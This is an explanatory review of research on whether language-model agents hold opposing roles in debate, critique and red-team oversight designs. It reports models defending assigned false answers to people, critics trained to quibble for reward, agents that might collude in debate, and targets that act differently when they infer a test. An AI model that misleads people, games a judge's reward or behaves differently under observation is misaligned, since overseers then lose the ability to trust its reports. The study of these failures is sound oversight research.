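# Whether language-model agents keep opposing roles through long debates and critiques

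## How debate, critique and red-team designs use opposing roles

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text that writes text in response to its input. It is usually called an agent when it has a task, a set of instructions and several turns in which to act. Since 2018, researchers have proposed supervising such agents by giving them opposing roles. Two agents argue for different answers, one agent criticises another's work, or one agent tries to provoke another into bad behaviour. These proposals are part of scalable oversight, the search for ways that people, or weaker models standing in for people, can supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. Each proposal relies on at least one agent continuing to look for faults in what another produces.

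### Debate before a judge, and consultancy

In judge-mediated debate, two agents argue for competing answers and a separate, usually weaker, judge decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the original game. Both agents see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues meant to train the agents by self-play, in which copies of one model compete. An exchange between two different models is called mixed-play.

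Dialogue systems in 2018 were not good enough to debate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, later tried debate with language models on a reading test. The debaters could see a science-fiction story that the judge could not. Each question came with the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and the experimenters assigned each debater one to defend. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time, seeing only what the other had written in earlier rounds. They could quote the story, and a tool marked which quotations matched the text. The judge then read the transcript and chose an answer.

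In consultancy, the comparison condition for debate, one agent argues for one answer and the judge questions it, with no opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced it as a baseline. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this is roughly what happens when a person questions a chatbot and decides whether to accept its answer. Khan and colleagues ran every consultancy twice, once with the consultant defending the right answer and once with it defending the wrong one, and allowed 300 words a round so that the judge read as much as in a debate. Language-model judges reached 76% accuracy with debate and 54% with consultancy. Human judges reached 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy.

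Those figures slightly overstate debate's advantage. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, and debate again beat consultancy. But they warn that consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still describes the experimental record as mixed.

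### Why a lie should be easier to refute than to tell

The 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues rests on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, an agent that wants to win does best by telling the truth, because a capable opponent will expose any lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds is an empirical question for each setting.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of attack and reply, not a full comparison of the two places, but that is enough because each side has picked the strongest point it could find. If Alice had dropped Alaska after Bob's first move and proposed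 Hawaii, she should have lost, because an agent that switches arguments admits defeat. Irving and colleagues concede that this rule would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they argue, but they were thinking of agents at the end of training, which already have their best arguments.

A counting problem shows why the opponent in a debate must keep objecting. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below about a million, and the judge can test a single number but cannot count them all. Alice must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to her total. If her total is false, at least one of these counts is false too, and Bob, her opponent, says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob points to a false count again, and after about twenty steps one number is left, which the judge tests. Bob has to object at every step, because if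 he finds the false half nineteen times and then stops, the false total stands.

The general form comes from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Write H(q, x, y) for the judge's verdict on question q after Alice has stated x and Bob has replied y. Alice deserves to win a two-step debate if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if there is some statement x which convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. With Alice alone the formula shrinks to ∃x H(q, x) = 1, and she can establish only what the judge is able to check directly. Adding further rounds adds further alternations of "there is" and "for every". If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play lets a judge of limited (polynomial) computing time settle every problem in the class PSPACE, meaning those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however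 long it runs. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach so far.

Bob is responsible for the "for every y" part. The judge reads only one of his possible replies and infers from its failure that the rest would fail too. That inference is sound only if Bob has looked for his best reply. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* describes the original approach as one in which a debater's inability to refute an argument could count as reliable proof of the other side. But if Bob has merely stopped trying, the transcript will also contain no refutation.

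Debate depends on one agent pointing out flaws in the other's arguments, which Irving and colleagues write "requires an adversarial game". They saw two ways agents could stop opposing each other during training. Both agents might become honest, forget how to point out flaws from lack of practice, and then lose to the first one that goes back to lying. Or, if the designers rewarded both agents whenever both seemed honest, the two could collude on false statements that agree with each other.

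The argument for debate depends on agents giving up only after a real search for a flaw. They don't have to defend opposite answers. In the 2018 game, the agents choose what to argue for and may choose the same thing, so neither has to lie. An agent may also concede, which means explicitly accepting the other side's answer or objection. A debate properly ends when one agent sees no reply that would change the judge's mind and resigns.

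In the 2018 paper's one experiment, holding an agent to its claim helped the judge. Two players saw an image of a handwritten digit and revealed six pixels between them to a judge, itself a small neural network. One player was honest and the other had to pass the image off as a different digit. The judge recognised 59.4% of images from six random pixels. With debate, the honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if the liar could leave it open. The players were search programs, so the experiment tested the rules of the game and offers almost no evidence about how language models behave. Theorists have kept revising those rules, partly because of obfuscated arguments, which are persuasive but very hard for a judge to evaluate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes one of the newest versions.

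### Agents that revise, criticise or probe

Multi-agent debate shares a name with these designs but has a different purpose. Several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise, and a vote or a judge settles the final answer. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) mostly used three copies of one model and two rounds. In one of their examples, the agents had to count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answered 225 and the other answered 595, which is correct. After reading the second agent's solution, the first changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595. On simple arithmetic, the method raised accuracy from 67% for a single agent to about 82%.

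These debates aim for agreement, so an agent that abandons its answer is doing what the designers hoped. Even so, Du and colleagues found their agents rather "agreeable", perhaps because of how developers train chat models. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

Proposer-critic debate is closer to ordinary review. One agent proposes and defends an answer, and a second agent says whether it agrees and argues why. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used this design on programming problems and abstract puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The critic records "agree" or "disagree" with the proposed solution before either agent speaks, both then speak for two rounds, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The critic is free to agree, and both agents can win.

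Developers can also use a critic to train the proposer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weaker model judged the exchange, and its verdicts served as the training signal. Early critics learned to win by writing at length because the judge favoured long answers. A word limit stopped that but left less room to explain a subtle error. A critic can therefore stay strongly opposed to the proposer and still give the judge little useful information.

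Automated red-teaming tests a model without a debate. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) describes a setup in which one model writes test messages, a target model replies, and a classifier flags harmful replies. The classifier can be as simple as a few lines of code that look for a social security number. Newer tools, such as Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, test the target through long conversations. A researcher writes a short instruction about what to look for, and an auditor agent plans the test and carries it out over many turns. The auditor sends messages, invents tools and their results, and can roll the conversation back to try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript for traits such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri in assessing every one of its Claude models since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and has since handed its development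 to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Only the auditor takes an opposing role, while the target responds as if it were doing a job for a user, unless it infers that it is being tested.

### Where an agent's side comes from

A role is the job an agent has in an exchange, such as opposer, critic, buyer or red-team agent. Studies put agents on opposite sides in three different ways, and findings about one may not apply to the others.

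An assigned position is a side that an agent is told to argue, whether or not the model would have chosen it. Khan and colleagues assigned positions to their debaters. In multi-agent debate, each agent instead starts from an answer it reached itself. In other designs, an agent has a job, such as buying a car cheaply or auditing a model, and no answer to defend.

If an agent gives way while defending an assigned wrong answer, it may have returned to the answer it would have given anyway. If it gives up its own answer, it may have learned something, or it may have shown conformity, which means adopting another agent's answer because that agent holds it, without new reasons. A buyer that starts to praise the seller's terms has failed at its job, regardless of what the car is worth. This is echoing, or abandoning one's role to speak or decide as the partner's role would.

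Some designs mix assigned roles with agents' own views. A proposer and a critic each hold their own view, but the critic also has the job of checking. In the "open debate" of Kenton and colleagues, one debater takes the answer it prefers and the other must oppose it. For this condition, they reused debates with assigned positions instead of running new ones, and picked out the debater whose side matched the model's own answer when asked the question directly, so the arguments still came from agents acting under instruction.

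### What can fade while the label stays

In an invented example, a judge must decide whether a town should reopen a footbridge after a flood. One agent argues for reopening. The other is instructed to oppose it, and ends every round with the sentence "I maintain that the bridge should stay closed." The opposer starts with a good objection, that nobody has measured the piers since the water went down. The first agent answers that an engineer walked across last week and saw no cracks. In the second round, the opposer calls the visit reassuring and adds that a measurement would still be useful. In the third, it praises the plan for monthly inspections and says it should take care of most worries. In the fourth, it suggests wording for the notice at the gate.

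In a debate about reopening a bridge, the opposing agent objected that nobody had measured the piers, but it had dropped its objections by the third round. Its official position, the side recorded for it in the protocol, never changed. Its manner also shifted, from that of an inspector to that of a colleague on the reopening committee. This is entrainment, the movement of an agent's wording, manner or stance toward its partner's during an exchange. Entrainment can occur without any loss of substance, since a polite opposer may still press the point about the piers. The transcript shows the agent's stated stance, which it argues within the exchange, but does not directly show its private stance, which it gives when asked outside the exchange. The agent may therefore have thought the bridge safe from the start.

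Counting changes in official position would miss any weakening in the arguments, and many protocols leave no such changes to count. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines debate as a protocol in which each agent defends its initial answer and cannot switch, so every debate runs to the last round and ends in disagreement. Elasky and colleagues likewise bar a change of position within a round, and Khan and colleagues restate the assigned answer in every request for a new argument. A position that lasts under such rules reflects the rules, so any weakening has to be found in the arguments. Without specific advice to criticise in the second round and rebut in the third, Khan and colleagues' debaters often repeated themselves or built up their own case instead of criticising the opponent's. The prompts for consultants stressed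 the importance of not conceding, and a prompt for rewriting debate arguments told the model to repair any passage that had conceded by accident.

There are three competing views of what happens as these exchanges go on. The first is that roles weaken as agents converse. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) found that agents given roles such as buyer took on their partner's role in up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting. The second view is that agents told to oppose keep opposing, sometimes well after they should have conceded. The third, which Jiang and colleagues build into their protocol, is that giving way is often right, and that an agent should be free to adopt the other's answer when the other has the better argument.

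## The view that roles weaken as agents converse

The case for this view starts with conversations in which, with few exceptions, nobody was trying to mislead the agents. Most agents had a job or an opinion and were told to protect it, and their partners were only doing the same. If roles weaken under such mild conditions, a designer can't assume that an agent told to oppose another will still be doing so ten turns later.

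### Buyers that begin to sell

The largest study is on echoing, by Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce (revised March 2026). They gave each agent a job to do rather than an answer to defend. In the hotel version, a customer agent had to book a night in a king-size bed for at most $150, and a hotel agent had to bring in as much revenue as it could. Each had a private scoring rule. The customer, for example, gained a point for every dollar below the budget and lost one for every dollar above it. The agents saw each other's messages but not each other's tools, scores or reasoning. Other pairs negotiated over a car or a supply contract. Pairing 22 customer models with three sellers gave 66 configurations, which produced more than 2,500 conversations.

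In one hotel run, the agents agreed on $140 and the hotel confirmed the reservation. The customer, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then confirmed it again as if it were the hotel, writing, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" In a supply negotiation, a buyer running on OpenAI's o3 learned that the seller had no details on the battery cells the buyer wanted. The buyer replied by offering to sell 100,000 cells at $3.20 each.

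To count such cases, Shekkizhar and colleagues had GPT-4o read each completed conversation with a description of both jobs and report whether either agent had taken on the other's role, which one, and in which message. Human reviewers classified a sample of 150 conversations without seeing these verdicts and agreed with 91.1% of them, so echoing is unlikely to be an artifact of the judge. The exact rates are less certain. When four models judged the same sample, GPT-4o, which produced the published rates, found echoing in 28.0% of the conversations, the lowest of the four, and GPT-4.1 found it in 46.2%, the highest.

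Those rates ran from 5% to 70%, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in roughly two conversations out of three whatever the agents were trading, while GPT-4o ranged from 17% in supply contracts to 58% in car sales. Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. A developer who counted only finished deals would have noticed nothing, because 93.2% of all runs ended in one. (Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in those runs, so how often it wrecks a negotiation remains unknown.)

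An agent that drops its role doesn't necessarily get a worse deal. In one car sale, the dealer offered a Toyota for $35,500 and a backup camera for another $500. The customer, now talking like the dealer, proposed including the camera for a total of $35,000. The dealer agreed, which saved the customer $1,000.

### What reduced echoing and what did not

Step-by-step reasoning did little to reduce echoing. Models that reason before replying echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for models that don't. Increasing the reasoning effort made no difference, with rates of 32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9% at low, medium and high effort. The written reasoning rarely included a check of the agent's assigned role.

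Shekkizhar and colleagues also tried three versions of the role description. The shortest only named the job, the next added what a person in that job wants, and the most explicit told the customer that it was "not responsible for the hotel's business success, revenue, or occupancy goals". Some OpenAI models improved with the stronger wording, but Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed between 64% and 73% under all three.

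Changing the message format worked better. Each reply now had two fields, one in which the agent stated its role and one for the message, and only the message went to the partner. Echoing fell to 9% across 24 configurations of GPT and Claude Sonnet models. This figure isn't comparable with the 70%, because the Gemini models, which included the one that echoed most, couldn't reliably combine the format with their tools. Reminding agents of their role every few turns failed. The experimenters attached the reminder to the agent's own last message, and agents began copying it into what they sent. One customer agent confirmed the hotel agent's reservation, as if their roles were reversed, and then included the reminder that it was a customer.

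These results are good evidence that agents with different jobs can abandon them without being pressured, but weaker evidence about debate. Unlike debates, the negotiations were not zero-sum, since a more expensive room with a view can leave both agents better off. In a doctor-patient consultation, where the agents had no competing aims, most models echoed less, but the smallest Llama model's rate rose from 11.5% to 30%. The conversations were also limited to about twelve turns per agent, well below the twenty-turn debates that other researchers have run with assigned sides. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and the best of them, GPT-5, echoed in only 2% to 10% of conversations, depending on what it was buying.

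It is also unclear whether echoing starts late because the conversation has grown long or because the bargaining is over. Conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns on average, so an onset at turn 7.6 falls near the end, when the parties are confirming a deal. The buyer then has little left to do, and the most recent text to imitate is the seller's confirmation.

### Told to debate, and less stable for it

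An older experiment comes closer to debate. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, gave copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo national identities and asked them survey questions about international relations, such as whether the European Union should admit Ukraine. They let each agent choose its own answer but dropped agents whose answers did not fit the survey results for their country. Each agent answered privately before and after discussing the question in a group of five. The experimenters told some groups to collaborate and others to debate, which meant taking a stance, defending it and countering the other agents' arguments.

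Agents held on to their identities and opinions less firmly in debate than in collaboration, the opposite of what one would expect. In 3.12% of debate messages, an agent introduced itself with the wrong nationality, compared with 0.26% in collaboration. In the debate about Ukraine, the Spanish agent said it was French and argued for admission. After debates, 15.59% of private answers matched neither the agent's first answer nor anything anyone had argued, compared with 8.85% after collaboration. Even when all five agents had agreed at the start, 29% gave a different private answer after a debate and 15% after a collaboration.

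The last pair of figures is hard to explain by persuasion alone, because these groups contained no dissenter to begin with. Some of the movement is probably randomness in the model's output. The nationality count is also an imperfect measure, because Baltaji and colleagues found the cases by searching for phrases like "As an X agent". A debate may prompt more introductions of that kind, and so more chances to get one wrong. One result pointed the other way, with the agent that spoke first more likely to keep its private answer in a debate than in a collaboration.

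GPT-3.5-Turbo is several generations old, so its error rates should not be applied to current models. The experiment still matters for the first view because it shows that an agent can be told to argue and still fail to keep its point of view. Its private questions before and after the discussion could also reveal agents that had gone along with the group only in public.

### Agreeing more while knowing less

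Recent models also lose facts they brought to a discussion. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked these facts individually in *The Deliberative Illusion*. They took 710 moral dilemmas from an online forum and 1,044 news stories, had GPT-5 break each into short factual statements, and marked the statements that could change a reader's judgement. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position, yes or no. Over three rounds, the agents then read one another's posts and rewrote their own. The position was assigned only at the start. The prompt for later rounds allowed agents to change their minds but told them to keep the facts they knew as far as possible.

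In one dilemma, a woman has repeatedly reminded her boyfriend to renew his passport before a holiday they have both paid for. She asks whether it would be wrong to stop reminding him and travel alone. One agent started with six facts and the position that it would be wrong. Three rounds later, it said her choice wasn't wrong, though one last warning would be kinder. Its final post contained three facts, one of them from another agent. It no longer mentioned how long the passport had been out of date, which had been in its first post.

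Wan and colleagues score this by dividing the facts common to an agent's starting set and its final post by all the facts in either. If B is the starting set and B′ the set in the post,

J(B, B′) = |B ∩ B′| / |B ∪ B′|.

The agent in the passport case scores 2/7, or about 29%. The score drops both when an agent loses one of its own facts and when it learns one from another agent, so scores for single agents exaggerate the loss. It is safer to pool all the agents' facts and count how many survive anywhere in the group. By the third round, groups had lost between 22% and 72% of the facts that mattered for the judgement, depending on the model, the material and who could read whom.

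A model can be expected to lose some facts when it rewrites a paragraph three times, so a control condition had agents revise their posts without seeing anyone else's. On the news stories, GPT-4.1's coverage of the important facts fell by 19.2 percentage points when it worked alone and by 67.8 points in full discussion, so most of the loss came with the exchange. Some of that loss may not be capitulation, because an agent that must answer several others in a single paragraph has less room for its own evidence. A busy person might drop the same details.

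Positions narrowed at the same time. Entropy, which is zero when all agents take the same side and highest when they split evenly, fell from round to round. Wan and colleagues also found much lower entropy among the agents than in real discussions on social media. This suggests that agents converge where people go on disagreeing, but the evidence is weaker for the moral dilemmas, because the researchers kept only cases on which human judges had disagreed widely.

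The most useful result for oversight came from changing the prompt. Agents told to prioritise their original view and yield only to overwhelming evidence stayed much further apart in their positions than agents without that instruction, but they retained hardly any more of their facts. Similarly, the agent in the footbridge example kept opposing the reopening after it had stopped asking for a measurement.

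Losing facts can also lead to a wrong verdict. Wan and colleagues had groups of agents discuss moral cases that people agreed on and that a single model judged correctly from the full text. The groups got 19.2% of them wrong. In another test, on news stories, one agent argued from a false story while the others held enough true facts between them to refute it. The false story appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs.

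Groups that mixed models preserved facts about as well as their members' single-model results would predict. Groups made up of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept about 60% of the important facts in the news stories. In fully connected groups of a single model, the three kept 32%, 65% and 72%, an average of 56%.

### Why roles might weaken

Researchers have proposed several causes for this weakening but have tested them very unevenly. The best studied is that instructions lose influence as the conversation grows. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chat model talk to each other under different instructions, such as replying in French or being joyful. Within eight rounds, the agents followed their own instructions noticeably less and had begun to follow their partner's.

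A language model chooses each next word by giving a weight to everything already in its context, and the weights add up to one. Write π for the share that falls on the opening instructions. In a small Llama 2 model, Li and colleagues found that π stayed almost level while the agent was writing and dropped sharply from one turn to the next, after the partner had spoken. They then raised it artificially, replacing π with

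π′ = πᵏ, where k lies between 0 and 1.

With k = ½, an attention share of 0.04 becomes 0.2. Agents with this change followed their instructions better but were somewhat less accurate on a general knowledge test. Because the researchers intervened, the result is more than a correlation. Still, extra attention to the instructions might help even if something else caused the drift, so the experiment supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

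Reminders reduce drift in newer models but do not end it. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD in conversations of 28 turns. Repeating the full description of the student reduced drift by 35% to 38%. Short instructions naming the particular behaviours that had faded or become exaggerated reduced it by 87%, although the monitor that wrote them used the same rating scale that measured the drift. The smaller effect of repeating the full description suggests that fading instructions are not the only cause of drift, but this is weak evidence because each reminder was removed after a single reply. The study also tested a persona rather than an opposing role. The echoing study's results are harder to reconcile with fading instructions. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 seldom slipped, but when they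 did, it was at around turn three or four, long before their contexts could have become crowded.

A second tested cause is the way transcripts are labelled. Chat models learn from transcripts in which one speaker is labelled the user and the other the assistant. When two models talk, a carelessly assembled transcript can give an agent its partner's lines under a label that suggests they are its own. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, relabelled the history so that each agent saw its own messages as "self" and the other's as "partner", and changed nothing else. They tested all nine pairings of three models, with one agent playing a person in need of advice. Before the relabelling, human raters found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pairing. Afterwards they found none, though an automated judge still flagged 3% to 24%. Drift in the agents' descriptions of their own concerns,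 emotions and motives shrank but did not vanish, which suggests that echoing and the slower fading of a persona have partly different causes.

This is the cleanest experiment on what causes roles to weaken, and anyone designing a debate can check for the fault it found. That fault probably doesn't explain the Salesforce results. Each agent there kept its own version of the conversation, and the published code marks the agent's own messages with the assistant label. The buyers still echoed even though the labels seem to have been right.

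Even with correct labels, the seller's messages appear to the buyer agent in the position normally reserved for a user's. Developers train chat models to help users and to speak for businesses that serve them, but rarely to act as demanding customers. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that agents therefore return to the helper's role, and some of the agents' written reasoning fits this explanation. One Gemini buyer described its own booking requirements as what "the user" wanted and planned to report back. Luo and Laban propose a similar hypothesis. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a broader version, in which a model without a human partner settles into whatever character its training reinforced most.

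This explanation is still conjecture. Testing it would require training otherwise identical models with and without practice in being helpful, which none of these studies did. The main indirect evidence is that customers echoed more than sellers, as the explanation predicts. But Shekkizhar and colleagues chose the three seller models partly because they echoed little, while the customers included every model in the study, so much of the gap may come from which models played each role. The explanation also has to account for GPT-5, which developers also trained to be helpful.

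The last proposed cause is a feedback loop. One agent softens, the other takes this as a sign of what kind of conversation they are having and softens too, and small concessions build on each other. The car dealer that accepted its customer's sales talk without correcting it looks like one step in such a loop. Wan and colleagues' control condition shows that reading other agents' messages matters, but not which feature of the messages is responsible. Li and colleagues found that instructions faded even when the partner had none of its own, so the fading doesn't require a partner with a strong character. None of these studies varied only how much the partner concedes while holding everything else fixed, for instance by pairing the same opposer with one scripted opponent that never concedes and another that concedes a little in every round.

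## The view that adversarial roles hold, sometimes too firmly

Most agents in the echoing study were trying to close a deal, which gave them a reason to agree with their partner that a debater told to win doesn't have. Several experiments suggest that agents with a side to defend rarely change it, and that some keep defending it when they should stop.

### Confidence that rises with every round

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. In each debate, they assigned one model to propose the motion and another to oppose it. Each side gave an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, the model privately bet between 0 and 100 on winning and wrote down its reasons.

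If both debaters judged their chances well, their bets would add up to about 100. The average bet was 72.9 before either model had read anything from the other, and it rose to 77.7 after the rebuttals and 83.3 after the closing speeches. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished by rating their chances at 75% or more. Bets also rose, from 64.1 to 75.2, when a model debated a copy of itself and knew that its opponent was equally capable. Even when Prasad and Nguyen told the copies that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average bet rose from 50.0 to 57.1.

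A debater's confidence in winning doesn't show whether it kept its position, since it can expect to win while dropping its best points, or expect to lose and still argue to the end. The timing of the bets also favored high confidence. Both models wrote each speech at the same time, so each model bet just after finishing its own case and before reading its opponent's latest speech. The format also left little room for giving way, because every rebuttal had to quote a claim by the opponent and counter it. The debates were short too, at three rounds, though in other experiments some models have held an assigned side for twenty turns.

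The bets are more directly relevant to the resignation rule in Irving and colleagues' original game, which relies on a debater noticing that it has no good reply left. An agent that grows more confident whatever its opponent argues will rarely see a reason to resign.

### Defending false claims to people

A harder test of whether a model keeps an assigned position is to assign it a false one and let a person argue back. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each. The advisor had to defend an assigned answer, which was either true or false. In three experiments the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with explicit permission to state falsehoods.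 In a fourth it was either GPT-5 or another participant.

The models conceded in 4.0% of conversations. They conceded in 8.0% of those where they defended a false answer, and in only one of the 1,467 where they defended a true one. One question accounted for 48% of the models' concessions. It required the advisor to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its ten-day size on day five. The correct answer is day nine, one doubling before the end. GPT-4.5 gave up the false claim in 54% of attempts, while 11 of the 30 questions produced no concessions. The models therefore seem to keep an assigned position until simple arithmetic shows that it is false.

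Human advisors conceded in 6.4% of conversations, more than either model did on average, and 41% of those concessions came in the advisor's first message. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, partly because Jones and colleagues had removed the sourdough problem and others that had produced many concessions. But on the remaining questions, GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of the conversations in which it defended a false answer, so GPT-5 was probably firmer.

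Some advisors never argued their assigned side. A second search of the transcripts found this failure in 3.5% of the models' conversations and 9.1% of the human advisors'. Only about a third of these cases had already been counted as concessions. When the rest are included, models failed to hold their side in roughly 6% of conversations and human advisors in roughly 12%.

Among participants who disagreed at the start, models persuaded 71% when they did not concede and 8% when they did. The concessions may not have caused all of this difference, because a participant who argues well is both harder to persuade and more likely to get a concession. Nearly all the concessions came from models defending false answers, so participants who had disagreed from the start were nearly always right to keep disagreeing after a concession.

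Concessions also became more common over a session, from 0.8% of first conversations to 9.0% of fifth ones. Jones and colleagues kept all five conversations in one context window, and they suggest that models may follow instructions less well as the context grows. But the advisor also contradicted the participant every time in the fifth conversation, compared with half the time in the first four. In the third experiment, the fifth conversation also always had the advisor defend a false answer to a participant who was confident and correct.

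When defending false answers, models conceded in 11.0% of conversations with a participant who disagreed and 2.6% with one who agreed. If only this difference mattered, a rough calculation suggests that concessions on false answers would have risen from about 7% in first conversations to 11% in fifth ones, but they rose from 1.9% to 13.3%. Something else contributed, possibly the longer context or the choice of questions for the last conversation. The experiment can't separate the two. It is also weak evidence about one long debate on a single question, because the advisor took up a new question each time.

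### Answers that survive an argument

Agents that choose their own starting answers also tend to keep them, at least on matters of opinion. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, asked small committees of recent models 50 survey questions, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Each member chose one of the survey's options and wrote a paragraph defending it. In the two-member debates, the members then replied to each other for four turns. With each reply, a member recorded how far it agreed with the message it was answering and which option it now preferred, but its partner saw only the reply.

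Members switched options in 4.1% to 5.2% of turns, depending on which models took part, and mostly after accepting criticism. When a member strongly agreed with its partner's criticism, it switched every time in committees drawn from one model or model family, and 55% of the time in committees that mixed developers, though each figure rests on only 16 to 20 turns. Members that kept disagreeing after criticism switched in at most 3.1% of turns. Across debates, including those with three members, 92.2% to 96.6% of final answers matched the member's first answer.

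An agent can accept a criticism and keep its answer without being stubborn. In the debate about university education, Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra both rejected the idea that boys need it more, but GPT-5.6 Terra objected to two of Inkling's reasons, including the claim that university is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both objections and rewrote its paragraph, but kept its answer because neither objection disputed it.

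That example also points to a weakness in the evidence. Members often had little to disagree about, so an answer could easily survive a debate because nobody attacked it. Without an instruction about tone, members strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of the messages they answered. Even when Qian told them to be hostile and avoid agreeing without a good reason, copies of a single model mostly moved to qualified agreement. Strong disagreement appeared in nine of 7,797 replies.

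Qian's follow-up experiment is therefore more informative. In 300 cases, Qian privately told one member to argue against the main conclusion of the message it was answering, and recorded the partner's next reply. All the challengers reported disagreement, as instructed, and 76.0% of their partners disagreed in return. But only 7.7% of the partners switched options, compared with 6.4% in the same debates without the instruction. This is good evidence that one round of real opposition seldom changes an opinion a model has already stated. The experiment doesn't test whether the challenger would keep opposing its partner over many rounds, because each debate stopped after the partner's reply.

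Some models rated their own earlier paragraph lower after the forced objection, a change that their choice of option didn't show. Qian had them rate the paragraph from 1 to 7, once after neutral filler text and once after the objection. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B gave it 6.76 after the filler and 5.54 after the objection. Inkling's rating fell only from 6.99 to 6.79.

Another measurement suggests one reason why answers last. Given only the question and no chance to reason first, Qwen gave the option it had chosen an average probability of 45.9%. That probability rose to 93.0% once its own answer was part of the conversation. Qian attributes the increase to having stated an answer at all, not to anything the partner wrote. An agent's own messages are part of its context, so they could keep it on its side even as its opening instructions lose influence.

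### Training and selecting debaters to win

Developers can also make an agent more persistent by rewarding it for winning. In the simplest method, the model is left unchanged and writes several versions of an argument, and a program keeps the one that a judge model finds most convincing. Khan and colleagues (2024) selected arguments this way, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the model itself on debates between its own copies. On a reading test, judges were again more accurate with debaters trained to win, but the researchers found no such improvement with consultants trained to persuade a judge without an opponent.

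Both results concern the judge's accuracy, but the methods should affect persistence too. A draft that concedes a point normally makes its own side look weaker, so it will tend to lose to a draft that concedes nothing. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied in 2026 how much this kind of selection achieves. For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge model scored every pair. Suppose that N critiques are ranked from least to most damaging, and that a program draws n of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the most damaging one. The critique at rank r then survives with probability

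(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With N = 50 and n = 10, the most damaging critique comes up about 18% of the time instead of 2%. Adding an ordinary critic generally led to more correct solutions. Choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference, but the main experiments used 28 problems, so Arcadia Alignment could not rule out a small effect.

Training changes a critic's behaviour more than selection can. In the Google DeepMind experiment reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker judge voted eight times on each solution. If r was the share of votes in the proposer's favour, the proposer received a reward of r and the critic received

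1 − r.

The critic's default instructions described it as an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions, but the reward favoured quibbling. A critic that confirmed a solution could expect almost no reward, while one whose quibble swayed one vote in eight received 0.125.

The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so late in training. By the end, it behaved the same way whether its instructions were to be honest or to give the strongest possible evidence against the proposer. Some of its objections identified steps the proposer had skipped, while others were quibbles about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The experiment is the clearest evidence that developers can train an agent to keep opposing. But the critic spoke only once in each debate, so the experiment does not test how long its habit of objecting would last in conversation.

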